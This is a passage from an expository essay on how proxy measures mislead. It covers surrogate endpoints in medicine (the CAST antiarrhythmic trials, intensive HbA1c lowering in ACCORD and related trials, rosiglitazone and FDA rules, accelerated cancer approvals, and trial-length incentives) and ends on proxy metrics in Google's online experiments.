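A hospital with only its own records of treated patients might easily have drawn the opposite conclusion, that suppressing extra beats saves lives. Across CAST and its successor, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a third fewer deaths and arrests from abnormal rhythms than patients whose extra beats were hard to suppress, even after adjustment for other differences between them. A better explanation than a benefit from suppression is that hearts that respond easily to a drug are healthier. Xu and colleagues' medR system also evaluates a reward by comparing patients rather than treatments, so it would probably have rated suppressing extra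 beats favourably.

### CAST-II and the drug that seemed safer

The deaths in CAST came from encainide and flecainide, so the investigators continued with moricizine alone in a trial called CAST-II. They also looked for patients who could benefit more. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992), they enrolled people sooner after a heart attack, required them to have weaker hearts, and accepted more serious rhythm disturbances.

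CAST-II also included a comparison group from the start, a change that turned out to matter more. In CAST, every patient took a drug during the opening phase, and only those who survived it and responded to a drug entered the comparison with placebo. That design could not detect deaths that the drugs caused in the first days. During the first two weeks of CAST-II, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who received placebo or no treatment.

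Patients who got through the first two weeks did no better on moricizine than on placebo. In the later phase there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from abnormal rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators stopped the trial early, partly because the chance of finding a survival benefit had fallen below 8%. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) quotes their conclusion that suppressing extra beats with moricizine was "not only ineffective but also harmful."

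Choosing a target closer to the mechanism does not always prevent such mistakes, because the target can still leave out something that matters. If fatal rhythms depend on a short wave, a drug that lengthens the wave should prevent them. The drug d-sotalol does this by extending the heart muscle's recovery time. In the SWORD trial, which recruited people with weak hearts after a heart attack, 5.0% of those on d-sotalol died, compared with 3.1% on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Lane and Tinker point out that extending recovery too far can cause a different dangerous rhythm, and that the trial allowed doses nobody would use now.

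### Has medicine learned too much from CAST?

After CAST, doctors stopped giving flecainide to nearly anyone with a structural heart abnormality. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* that this applied the result well beyond the kind of patients in the trial. Most of those patients had recently had a heart attack, many had weak hearts, and about a third had never had treatment to restore blood flow through blocked arteries. The risk may be much smaller for someone whose old heart attack left little scar and whose arteries have since been reopened. Flecainide is also useful for atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that causes real symptoms, whereas patients in CAST were treated for extra beats that most of them barely noticed.

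The evidence for using flecainide more widely comes mostly from patient records. In one study of people with atrial fibrillation and stable coronary artery disease, 9.1% of the 1,114 who took flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients who took a different class of drug. But doctors who remember CAST presumably give flecainide to the patients they consider safest, and matching on recorded characteristics removes only part of the resulting difference between the groups. Another study found similar ten-year survival with and without artery disease, but it included only people who had taken flecainide for at least a year. The deaths in CAST occurred over an average of ten months, so this second study would have missed many patients like those who died.

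The largest study reviewed also found that, among patients with obstructed arteries, those who took flecainide or a similar drug had almost four times the risk of a poor outcome compared with those who took sotalol. Karakasis and colleagues sensibly describe the evidence as a reason to run new trials and do not yet recommend changing practice. How well a measurement tracks survival can depend on the patient as well as the drug, so a trial answers the question only for patients reasonably like those enrolled.

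### Blood sugar as a target

HbA1c, a blood measurement used in diabetes, has a much better claim to be useful. It is the share of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, that has sugar attached, and it reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. It is usually below about 5.7% in people without diabetes. High blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the eyes and kidneys, and people with diabetes also have more heart attacks and strokes.

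HbA1c is also easy to evaluate. Suppose it varies between patients with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A trial with 84 patients in each group would then have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that lowers it by half a point, and could finish within months. A trial of the same drug's effect on deaths would need thousands of patients and several years.

Observational studies suggested that lower HbA1c was better. Landman, van Hateren and colleagues (2010) cite an estimate that each one-point reduction in HbA1c was associated with 14% fewer heart attacks, 12% fewer strokes and 14% fewer deaths. If lowering HbA1c caused these differences, patients whose doctors brought it close to normal should live longer.

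The North American ACCORD trial tested intensive glucose lowering in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had heart disease or were at high risk of it. Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, report that half aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% and half for 7.0% to 7.9%. Within a year, the intensive group's median HbA1c had fallen from 8.1% to 6.4%, compared with 7.5% in the standard group. The observational estimate implied that this 1.1-point gap would reduce deaths by about 15%.

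Deaths rose by 22% instead (95% interval 1% to 46%). The intensive group had 257 deaths, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the investigators ended the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years. The interval only just excludes no effect, so the evidence of harm is much weaker than in CAST, but the evidence against the predicted benefit is strong. The main outcome, which combined nonfatal heart attacks, nonfatal strokes and deaths from heart and artery disease, was 10% less common in the intensive group, which could have been due to chance. Nonfatal heart attacks fell by about a quarter, so the treatment seems to have improved one outcome that patients cared about while worsening another.

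### Four trials compared

Three other large trials compared more and less intensive control of blood sugar. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS) enrolled people with newly diagnosed diabetes. ADVANCE recruited in 20 countries, and the Veterans Affairs Diabetes Trial (VADT) recruited American veterans who had had diabetes for an average of more than a decade. In the last column of the table, a figure below 1 means fewer deaths with intensive treatment.

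| Trial | Patients | HbA1c, intensive and standard | Ratio of deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPDS (1998) | 3,867 | 7.0% and 7.9% | 0.94 (0.80 to 1.10) |
| ACCORD (2008) | 10,251 | 6.4% and 7.5% | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) |
| ADVANCE (2008) | 11,140 | 6.5% and 7.3% | 0.93 (0.83 to 1.06) |
| VADT (2009) | 1,791 | 6.9% and 8.4% | 1.07 (0.81 to 1.42) |

The average of the four results, weighted by precision, is a ratio of 1.00 (0.92 to 1.08). Lowering HbA1c by about one point therefore had no detectable effect on deaths during these trials. The interval rules out the 14% reduction that the observational figures had led people to expect. The average should be read with some caution, though, because the patients and treatments varied between trials, and ACCORD's result differed from those of UKPDS and ADVANCE.

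Intensive treatment did better at limiting damage to small blood vessels. In UKPDS it reduced small-vessel complications by 25%. In ADVANCE, 4.1% of the intensive group developed new or worse kidney disease, compared with 5.2% of the standard group. In ACCORD, among patients whose eyes were examined, eye damage progressed over four years in 7.3% of the intensive group and 10.4% of the standard group. *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* describes intensive treatment in ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT as successful against small-vessel disease but without a clear effect on the main cardiovascular outcome.

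Even this evidence depends partly on other proxies. Most of the kidney benefit in ADVANCE was less protein in the urine, and much of the benefit in UKPDS was less laser treatment of the eye. Patients care about kidney failure and blindness, which were too rare in these trials to give such a clear result. Blood sugar is nevertheless linked more directly to these complications than to death, because high blood sugar itself damages the blood vessels in the kidneys and eyes, whereas people with diabetes die of many things.

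UKPDS also gives the best reason not to dismiss HbA1c as a guide to survival. The researchers followed the patients for ten years after the trial ended. The difference in HbA1c between the groups disappeared within a year, but the people who had originally received intensive treatment with insulin or similar drugs went on to have 15% fewer heart attacks and 13% fewer deaths, and both differences were statistically significant. Counting deaths only during the trial would not have shown this benefit, so HbA1c may have been the better guide for people with newly diagnosed diabetes.

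### Which patients died in ACCORD

*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010) found that within ACCORD's intensive group, each additional percentage point of average HbA1c went with a 66% higher risk of death. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the extra deaths came from pushing blood sugar too low. The intensive group's risk appeared higher than the standard group's only among people whose average HbA1c had stayed above 7%. People in the intensive group whose HbA1c fell little or not at all in the first year also seemed to be at greater risk than similar patients in the standard group.

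Other evidence suggests that a low HbA1c was not dangerous in itself. The intensive group in ADVANCE reached 6.5%, almost the same level as in ACCORD, without any sign of extra deaths. Few deaths in ACCORD were attributable to dangerously low blood sugar, according to NEJM Journal Watch, although such episodes were more common under intensive treatment. ACCORD's intensive group also used more drugs, as *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* describes, and more of its patients gained over 10 kilograms.

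One possible explanation is that doctors kept adding drugs for patients who did not respond, because their blood sugar was still above the target. These patients would have had the side effects of intensive treatment without the benefit. Another is that whatever made their blood sugar hard to control, such as more advanced disease or difficulty taking medicines as prescribed, also made them more vulnerable. Riddle and colleagues did not plan their analysis before the trial began, and they warn that events during treatment could have influenced the results.

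Only the random assignment in ACCORD shows the effect of pursuing a low HbA1c, and that policy increased deaths. The comparison between responders and non-responders does not show that doctors should have tried harder to bring everyone below 7%. The equivalent comparison in CAST was badly misleading, because patients whose measurements responded easily were more likely to survive even though the drugs that produced the response caused deaths.

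### Rosiglitazone and the 2008 requirement

Two drugs can lower blood sugar equally well but affect the heart differently. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43% (95% interval 3% to 98%). Most of those trials had measured blood sugar over months, so together they recorded only 158 heart attacks. Critics pointed out that the result depended on how one handled the trials with no heart attacks.

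RECORD, a trial designed to study the heart, followed in 2009. It covered 4,447 patients and found no overall increase in deaths or hospital admissions from heart and artery disease. Its confidence interval for heart attacks ran from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase, so it could not settle the original question. It did find that rosiglitazone doubled the risk of heart failure. In 2010, European regulators suspended the drug and the FDA restricted it. The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013, after independent experts reviewed the deaths and heart attacks in RECORD. Doctors had prescribed rosiglitazone to millions of people, and a decade after its approval nobody could say with confidence whether it caused heart attacks.

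The FDA responded to the dispute in December 2008 by asking companies for evidence that new diabetes drugs did not harm the heart. Before approval, a company had to show that its drug raised the risk of major heart events by no more than 80%, using the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the company could not also rule out a 30% increase, it generally had to run another trial after approval.

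Ruling out an increase in heart attacks and strokes is much harder than measuring blood sugar, because a trial has to record many of these events. For a drug that has no effect on the heart, a company would need about 122 heart attacks, strokes or similar events to have a 90% chance of ruling out an 80% increase, and about 611 to have the same chance of ruling out a 30% increase. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, recording 611 means following about 10,000 people for three years. Companies complained about the expense, and in 2020, after most of the trials had found no excess of heart attacks or strokes, the FDA proposed replacing the requirement with a less demanding one.

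Two diabetes drugs reduced deaths by more than their effect on HbA1c would predict, a result the trials had not been designed to find. In the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial, reported in 2015, 7,020 people with diabetes and heart or artery disease took either a placebo or empagliflozin, which makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Those on empagliflozin were 32% less likely to die. Their HbA1c was only about half a point lower than the placebo group's at first, and the gap narrowed later. A half-point difference should have reduced deaths by about 7%, according to the observational estimate. Liraglutide, a different type of drug, reduced deaths by 15% in another trial with a similarly small effect on HbA1c.

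Most of the benefit of empagliflozin therefore probably comes from something other than lowering blood sugar. A trial of dapagliflozin, a related drug, supports this. It enrolled 4,744 people with heart failure, more than half of whom did not have diabetes, and the drug reduced worsening heart failure and deaths from heart disease by 26%. The benefit was similar in people without diabetes, whose blood sugar hardly changed. Saxagliptin, by contrast, lowered HbA1c without preventing heart attacks or strokes, and more patients on it went into hospital with heart failure. Someone choosing between these drugs by HbA1c alone would have had no reason to prefer the ones that save lives.

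Insisting on the harder outcome therefore protected patients from a bad drug and also revealed the value of a good one. A search guided only by a proxy can overlook a good option for the same reason it can accept a bad one. If the FDA had not asked for evidence about the heart, companies would probably have sold empagliflozin as a modest way to lower blood sugar.

Doctors now base part of the treatment decision on HbA1c. In its 2025 standards, the American Diabetes Association recommends a target below 7% for many adults, a lower one if the patient can reach it safely, and a higher one if the patient is frail or the treatment does more harm than good. For people with type 2 diabetes who also have heart disease, heart failure or chronic kidney disease, it recommends drugs with a proven benefit for those conditions, whatever their HbA1c.

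### The wrong direction, or the right one taken too far

Flecainide suppressed extra beats in patients who had had a heart attack but shortened their lives, so ρ in the gain formula was negative for this kind of treatment. Counting extra beats more accurately would only have made doctors more confident in the drug, and nothing in CAST suggests that aiming for less suppression would have made it beneficial. The remedy was to stop using extra-beat counts to choose such drugs.

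HbA1c tracks the goal better than that, but only part of it. Lowering it protects the eyes and kidneys, and perhaps the heart over decades if treatment starts early. The biostatistician David DeMets writes in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that a surrogate may track one outcome that matters to patients and not others. The trouble in ACCORD began when doctors lowered HbA1c much more aggressively in people who stood to benefit less and faced greater risks. For these patients, a more modest target is a remedy, because it keeps most of the protection without the most aggressive treatment.

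ACCORD does not exactly fit the extremal form of Goodhart's law, because the patients who reached the lowest HbA1c values did comparatively well. The effort to lower HbA1c was extreme, however, and HbA1c does not measure how many drugs a patient is taking or their other effects on the body. A designer who rewarded a program for lowering HbA1c could stop the reward from rising once a patient was below 7%. That would protect patients already below 7%, but it would still encourage the program to keep adding drugs for those stuck at 8%, who seem to have been the ones at risk. The reward would also need a penalty for the treatment itself or for its known harms.

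Before the trials, the evidence for targeting extra beats was not obviously weaker than the evidence for targeting HbA1c. Both measurements predicted death across thousands of patients, had a plausible mechanism behind them and responded well to drugs. Doctors learned that extra beats were a dangerous target and HbA1c merely an incomplete one by assigning treatments at random and counting deaths.

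## Surveys of many trials: how often surrogate endpoints mislead

Flecainide and intensive glucose lowering became well known because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often surrogate endpoints mislead. To estimate that, researchers have to take a complete set of trials or drugs, whatever the results, and compare effects on the surrogate with what happened to patients. The best such surveys cover cancer drugs, because regulators approve many of them on surrogates and then ask companies for further trials.

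### What makes a surrogate valid

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the year of the first CAST results. He wanted to call a measurement a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. In practice, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve our prediction:

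probability of the outcome, given surrogate and treatment = probability of the outcome, given surrogate alone

Prentice described his criterion as rather restrictive. An invented trial shows why it needs to be. Suppose 1,000 patients take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo, and doctors then measure a blood marker that is either normal or high.

| Group | Deaths with a normal marker | Deaths with a high marker | All deaths |
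|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 20 of 400 (5%) | 90 of 600 (15%) | 110 |
| Drug | 88 of 800 (11%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 130 |

The drug doubles the number of patients with a normal marker, and in both groups patients with a normal marker die less often. Someone who knew only the placebo group's death rates would expect the drug to reduce deaths from 110 to 70. But the drug also raises everyone's risk of death by six percentage points through another effect, so deaths rise to 130. Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases like this, where a treatment improves a marker and a better marker is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment still does harm.

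This marker would fail Prentice's criterion, because patients with a normal marker die at different rates on the drug and on placebo. But researchers can only find that out by counting deaths in a trial of this particular drug, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

The paradox can occur without a side effect. Suppose a drug raises a beneficial marker by 10 points in 80 of 100 patients, but the marker has no influence on whether those patients live. In the other 20, the drug lowers the marker by 10 points, which makes each of them five percentage points more likely to die. The marker rises by 6 points on average, but the drug causes one extra death. Raising everyone's marker by 10 points would have prevented one death. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the general case, in which a treatment improves the surrogate on average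 and improving the surrogate helps on average, but the treatment harms patients on average. Prentice's criterion also concerns averages, and *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which it holds for a population but does not rule out the paradox for individuals.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the risk that a surrogate will mislead. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate predict the outcome only because of confounding? Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome? Answering them takes medical judgement as well as statistics, and there is least evidence to inform that judgement when a drug is new.

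### Comparing effects across trials

Statisticians now usually rely on a more practical test, which requires many randomised trials. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish two links between a surrogate and survival. The link across patients is the one that misled doctors about extra heartbeats. The link across trials holds if treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve survival more. Statisticians measure the link across trials by R², the share of the variation in effects on the final outcome that effects on the surrogate can account for. R² is roughly the square of ρ in the gain formula.

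The two links can differ greatly. Some patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery. If the surgeon then finds no cancer left, doctors call this a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the other patients' risk of a later event such as a recurrence or death (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet the trial-level R² was 0.03 (interval 0 to 0.25), so how much a drug raised the rate of complete responses barely predicted how much it would reduce those events. The FDA nevertheless accepts complete response as grounds for provisional approval, though it requires evidence on long-term outcomes for full approval.

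A different surrogate, disease-free survival, works well for breast cancer patients taking drugs after surgery for early HER2-positive cancer, a type with too much of a particular growth protein. Its trial-level R² with overall survival was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) in an analysis of eight trials with 21,480 patients, which left out one trial with an outlying result. The surrogate also saves time, because it takes about six years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

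A surrogate can also become less reliable. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival (the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies) had an R² of 0.98 when only one family of drugs was available as a second treatment, but 0.46 in a later and much larger set of trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may weaken the link, because a patient's survival depends less on the drug under test.

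Doctors can break the link between a surrogate and survival by acting on the surrogate. If they give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours did not disappear, those patients may live as long as the others, and two drugs with very different response rates may lead to the same survival. This could happen even if the initial drugs affected survival only through the surrogate.

### Larger effects on surrogates

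Surrogates can mislead about the size of a benefit as well as its direction. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013) examined randomised trials published in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006. Trials whose main outcome was a surrogate tended to report larger effects than trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, and neither risk of bias nor other trial characteristics explained the difference.

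That does not show that the surrogates were wrong, because the two sets of trials tested different treatments, and a drug should affect something close to its mechanism more than it affects death. But a doctor who assumes that a large improvement in a surrogate means an equally large benefit to patients will usually be too optimistic.

Comparing the same drug on both kinds of outcome would be more informative, but it is hard to do. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* looked for later trials of treatments that the FDA had approved on surrogate markers. Its exploratory comparison included only three postapproval trials that measured outcomes relevant to patients. The original surrogate trials reported larger effects than those three, but later trials rarely tested exactly the same treatment against the same alternative.

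### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

Since 1992 the FDA has offered *accelerated approval* for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can sell the drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, but must then run a confirmatory trial. For cancer drugs the surrogate is typically tumour shrinkage or progression-free survival. The FDA also accepts surrogates for many ordinary approvals.

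Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined all 54 cancer drug approvals between 2008 and 2012. According to Healio's *Few cancer drugs demonstrate OS benefit at time of FDA approval* (2015), 36 relied on a surrogate, including all 15 accelerated approvals and 21 of the 39 traditional ones. Kim and Prasad then searched for survival results published up to August 2015. The ASCO Post's *Few Oncology Drugs Approved on Surrogate Endpoints Currently Have Evidence* and National Center for Health Research's *Approved But Not Proven* both report that five of the 36 drugs had improved survival, 18 had not, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown.

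Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval*, used a longer follow-up and a broader definition of benefit than the earlier survey. They followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each, and counted an improvement in either survival or quality of life as a benefit. By that standard, 20 approvals had shown a benefit, 19 had not, and 7 still had no results.

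*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed update. It covers 90 accelerated cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for a particular use of a drug. The researchers looked for survival results up to November 2024 and found a survival benefit for 27 of the 90.

| Survey | Approvals | Benefit shown | No benefit shown | Unknown |
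|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Prasad (survival) | 36 | 14% | 50% | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues (survival or quality of life) | 46 | 43% | 41% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues (survival) | 90 | 30% | 33% | 37% |

Excluding the unknowns, about a fifth to a half of these approvals led to a demonstrated benefit. The range partly reflects what each team counted as a benefit. The last two surveys are not independent, because they cover many of the same drugs.

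These figures cover only drugs that did well enough on a surrogate to reach the market, so they aren't quite error rates for surrogates. Nobody followed the drugs that companies abandoned because of poor surrogate results, and some of those drugs might have prolonged lives. For a fair comparison, we would also need to know how often drugs chosen in some other way help patients, since most experimental cancer drugs fail by any standard.

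Many confirmatory trials measure a surrogate again, so a drug can pass through both stages of approval without anyone establishing whether patients live longer. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions from accelerated to regular approval relied on surrogates. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) covers a longer period, from 1992 to 2022, and reports a significant effect on survival in 34 of 102 confirmatory trials.

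### No benefit shown, or shown to do harm

A drug in the "no benefit shown" column may still have helped patients. The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit, or patients in the comparison group may have received an equally good treatment when their cancer grew. A patient may also value slower tumour growth if it delays pain. Of the 35 confirmatory trials in the 2025 survey that reported on quality of life, 14 found a significant difference.

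Evidence of harm to survival is much rarer. Naci and colleagues estimated how many years of life each of their 90 approvals had added for older patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme, by giving them earlier access than a confirmatory trial would have allowed. They estimated no gain for 41 approvals, a gain of up to half a year per patient for 35, and a gain of half a year or more for 10. Only four approvals appeared to shorten lives, and some of those losses may be due to chance, because the calculation used survival results whether or not they were statistically significant.

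On this evidence, few cancer surrogates have failed as badly as extra heartbeats did in CAST. A more common result is an expensive drug with side effects and no demonstrated effect on survival, which still does some damage. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that drugs from the FDA's faster routes more often lead to later safety actions, such as new warnings, than drugs from the standard route. A new warning doesn't mean that a drug does more harm than good, but side effects leave a patient worse off if the drug doesn't help them.

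Accelerated approval also added an estimated 76,164 years of life among 178,708 patients, or about five months each on average, according to Naci and colleagues. Three approvals for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the gain, while 48% of patients received drugs for uses with no survival benefit. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts commonly consider good value.

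How long a drug stays on provisional approval matters as much as how often the surrogate is right. Of the six breast cancer drugs given provisional approval, three turned out to prolong life. Their provisional status lasted an average of 16 months, compared with 36 months for the three without a survival benefit. Most patients therefore received a drug that did not prolong life, and 31,245 people gained only 1,648 years of life in total.

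The FDA has become quicker to correct some mistakes. According to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (American Association for Cancer Research, 2024), the time it took for a drug without clinical benefit to leave the market fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years during the period that Liu and colleagues studied. A proxy does less damage when someone promptly checks it against the intended goal and acts on the result.

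Some researchers think randomised trials understate the benefits. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than with existing treatments for solid tumours. Its lead authors work for the drug company Genentech. More importantly, doctors chose who received the new drugs, so the comparison could have the same bias as the patient records discussed earlier.

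### Surrogates that served patients well

For chronic diseases other than cancer, the main problem is missing evidence. *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic chronic disease treatments* (Wallach and colleagues, 2024) examined 37 markers, for 32 diseases, from the FDA's published table of surrogates that companies may use. It searched for studies that pooled clinical trials to test whether effects on the marker were linked to effects on patients. It found no such studies for 22 of the markers and at least one for each of the other 15, but few of these studies reported strong evidence. Some of the untested markers may be excellent, and the FDA may have other reasons to trust them, but nobody can calculate how often they mislead.

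A few surrogates have a much better record. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* gives HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, as one example of a marker regulators use to predict a serious outcome, in this case AIDS. The virus causes the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying, so most of their benefit has to come from lowering the viral load. After drug combinations that suppressed the virus came into use in the mid-1990s, annual AIDS deaths in the United States fell from about 50,000 in 1995 to fewer than 20,000 in 1998. Many more people would have died if regulators had waited several years to count deaths before approving each new drug.

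*Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* calls blood pressure a well-established marker for heart and artery disease, unlike HbA1c and several others. The evidence for this comes from lowering chronically high blood pressure, so it does not support rewarding a sepsis program for raising blood pressure.

### When a whole field prefers quick results

Companies choose which treatments to develop as well as how to measure them, and they may prefer projects they can evaluate quickly. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) tested this in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, using data from nearly four decades of cancer trials.

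If a company must show that its drug prolongs life, the trial takes longer when patients survive longer. Budish and colleagues give the example of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company sponsored the first, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread and took three years. The government's National Cancer Institute paid for the second, which enrolled men whose cancer was still localised and took 18 years.

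American patents last 20 years, and drug companies normally file them before trials in patients begin. A three-year trial would therefore leave 17 years of protection, and an 18-year trial would leave two, ignoring the partial extensions that some drugs receive. Patients go on benefiting after the patent expires, but the company's profits largely disappear. In the simplest version of the model, where companies are no more impatient than society, the share of a drug's useful life for which the company has a monopoly is:

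company's share = 1 − δ^(years of patent left)

Here δ is how much a year of use is worth compared with the year before, allowing for discounting and the chance that something better replaces the drug. If δ is 0.95, the company's share is 58% after the three-year trial and 10% after the 18-year one. Managers who care too much about short-term profits would widen the gap.

To test the prediction, Budish and colleagues divided cancers by organ and stage into 201 groups, such as localised lung cancer. They took survival rates from American cancer registries and used the five-year rate as a proxy for how long a trial would take. They then counted the trials from 1973 to 2011 that patients in each group could join.

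Nearly 12,000 trials were for patients whose cancer had spread, who had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 were for patients with localised cancer, whose survival rate was about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, compared with more than 17,000 for cancers that had come back. Across the 201 groups, each additional ten percentage points of survival was associated with about 9% fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost made little difference.

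This pattern alone doesn't show that the length of trials deters companies. Progress on early cancers might be scientifically harder, or patients might be less willing to pay for treatment. Budish and colleagues therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted blood cell counts and related measures as surrogates. With a surrogate, a trial need not take longer just because patients live longer. In their sample of approvals, 92% of drugs for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53% of drugs for other cancers.

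Blood cancers showed no shortage of research on patients with good survival prospects. At the same survival rate, they had about twice as many trials as other cancers. But where patients die quickly, and a surrogate therefore saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. Blood cancers simply being easier to study would not explain this pattern, because that should have attracted extra trials at every survival rate. An explanation without surrogates would need some other advantage that applied only to blood cancers with long survival.

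Even this would not prove that companies were making a mistake from society's point of view, since everyone prefers research that finishes sooner. So Budish and colleagues also compared publicly and privately funded trials. The number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9% for each ten-point increase in survival, and the number of privately funded trials fell by a further 4%. Public bodies had paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. The registry did not record a sponsor for about half of all trials, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing records were related to survival.

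The six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer fit the same explanation. Each had depended on either a surrogate or publicly funded trials. The makers of cervical cancer vaccines, for example, could show that their vaccines prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease, without waiting to see whether they prevented the cancer itself.

Budish and colleagues then estimated how many years of life were lost to the delays. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more in blood cancers than in other cancers, except among cancers whose survival rates were very low to begin with. If the other cancers had kept pace, their five-year survival rate in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. That equals about 1.07 years of life per patient, or 890,000 years among Americans diagnosed in 2003. The estimate is rough, with an interval equivalent to about 70,000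 to 1.7 million years. It depends on fairly few blood cancers, and it covers all the losses from slow trials, including those from delays that would exist even if companies had perfect incentives.

Survival is close to the intended goal, and the companies in this study could have measured it properly in every trial. But insisting on survival as the outcome drew research towards the patients who would die soonest, because their trials finished first. As with overlap weights, this changed which patients were studied without changing the outcome measured, and important questions received less study, as Imbens had feared. So a designer who refuses to use proxies can still end up choosing goals by how easily they can be evaluated.

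Good surrogates can reduce this distortion, and Budish and colleagues recommend investing in finding and validating them. Their formal argument assumes a surrogate that perfectly tracks the final outcome, and they warn that an invalid one could attract more research without helping patients live longer. Complete response in breast cancer, with an R² of 0.03, could have this effect. Blood cell counts in leukaemia appear to have been a better surrogate, since the extra trials were associated with larger gains in survival.

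Validating a surrogate takes long studies of the outcome it replaces, and a company that pays for them mostly helps its competitors. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded over several decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials helped confirm this, and the FDA came to accept both as surrogates. Companies then used them to win approval for most of the drugs that doctors now prescribe to prevent heart disease, including statins. These drugs could be tested quickly because other researchers had already spent decades recording who fell ill and who died.

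## Deployed systems: online experiments and a hospital risk score

Companies that run large websites can check a quick measurement against a slow one far more easily than drug companies can, because they can run hundreds of randomised experiments and compare the early and later numbers in each. A typical experiment lasts a week or two, and then the team decides whether to launch the change to everyone.

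*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) used more than 300 such experiments on a large recommendation system at Google. The north star metric was the number of daily active users. Experiments rarely change this number detectably within two weeks, and the early effect can differ from the later one, for example because a novelty wears off. The researchers therefore ran each experiment for 30 days, treated the last seven days as the long-term result, and compared 70 other metrics with it.

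### Sensitivity and directionality

They judged each metric on two properties, which correspond roughly to evaluability and fidelity:

sensitivity = share of past experiments in which the metric changed significantly

directionality = correlation, across past experiments, between the early effect on the metric and the long-term effect on the north star

Sensitivity rises with r in the gain formula. If true effects follow a bell curve, a metric with an r of 0.2 changes significantly in about 5.5% of experiments, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. This rises to 24% with an r of 0.8 and 54% with an r of 0.95.

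Across the 70 metrics at Google, the more sensitive ones tended to have lower directionality. The early count of daily active users was the least sensitive metric and correlated best with the long-term count. A team that chose a metric by sensitivity alone would therefore probably have chosen a poor guide to long-term use.

The pattern may be weaker than it looks, because the early and late counts of daily active users come from the same people and shared noise probably raises the correlation between them. Zito and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the long-term results makes it hard to tell a shared effect from shared noise.

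### A proxy chosen for both properties

A company can also combine several of the 70 metrics into a weighted average. The researchers searched for such averages and kept the Pareto optimal ones, which no other average beat on both sensitivity and directionality. The averages with the highest directionality relied mostly on early daily active users. The most sensitive ones relied on metrics close to the change itself, such as whether a visitor to the home page found something worth watching.

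To choose between proxies, they used a single score:

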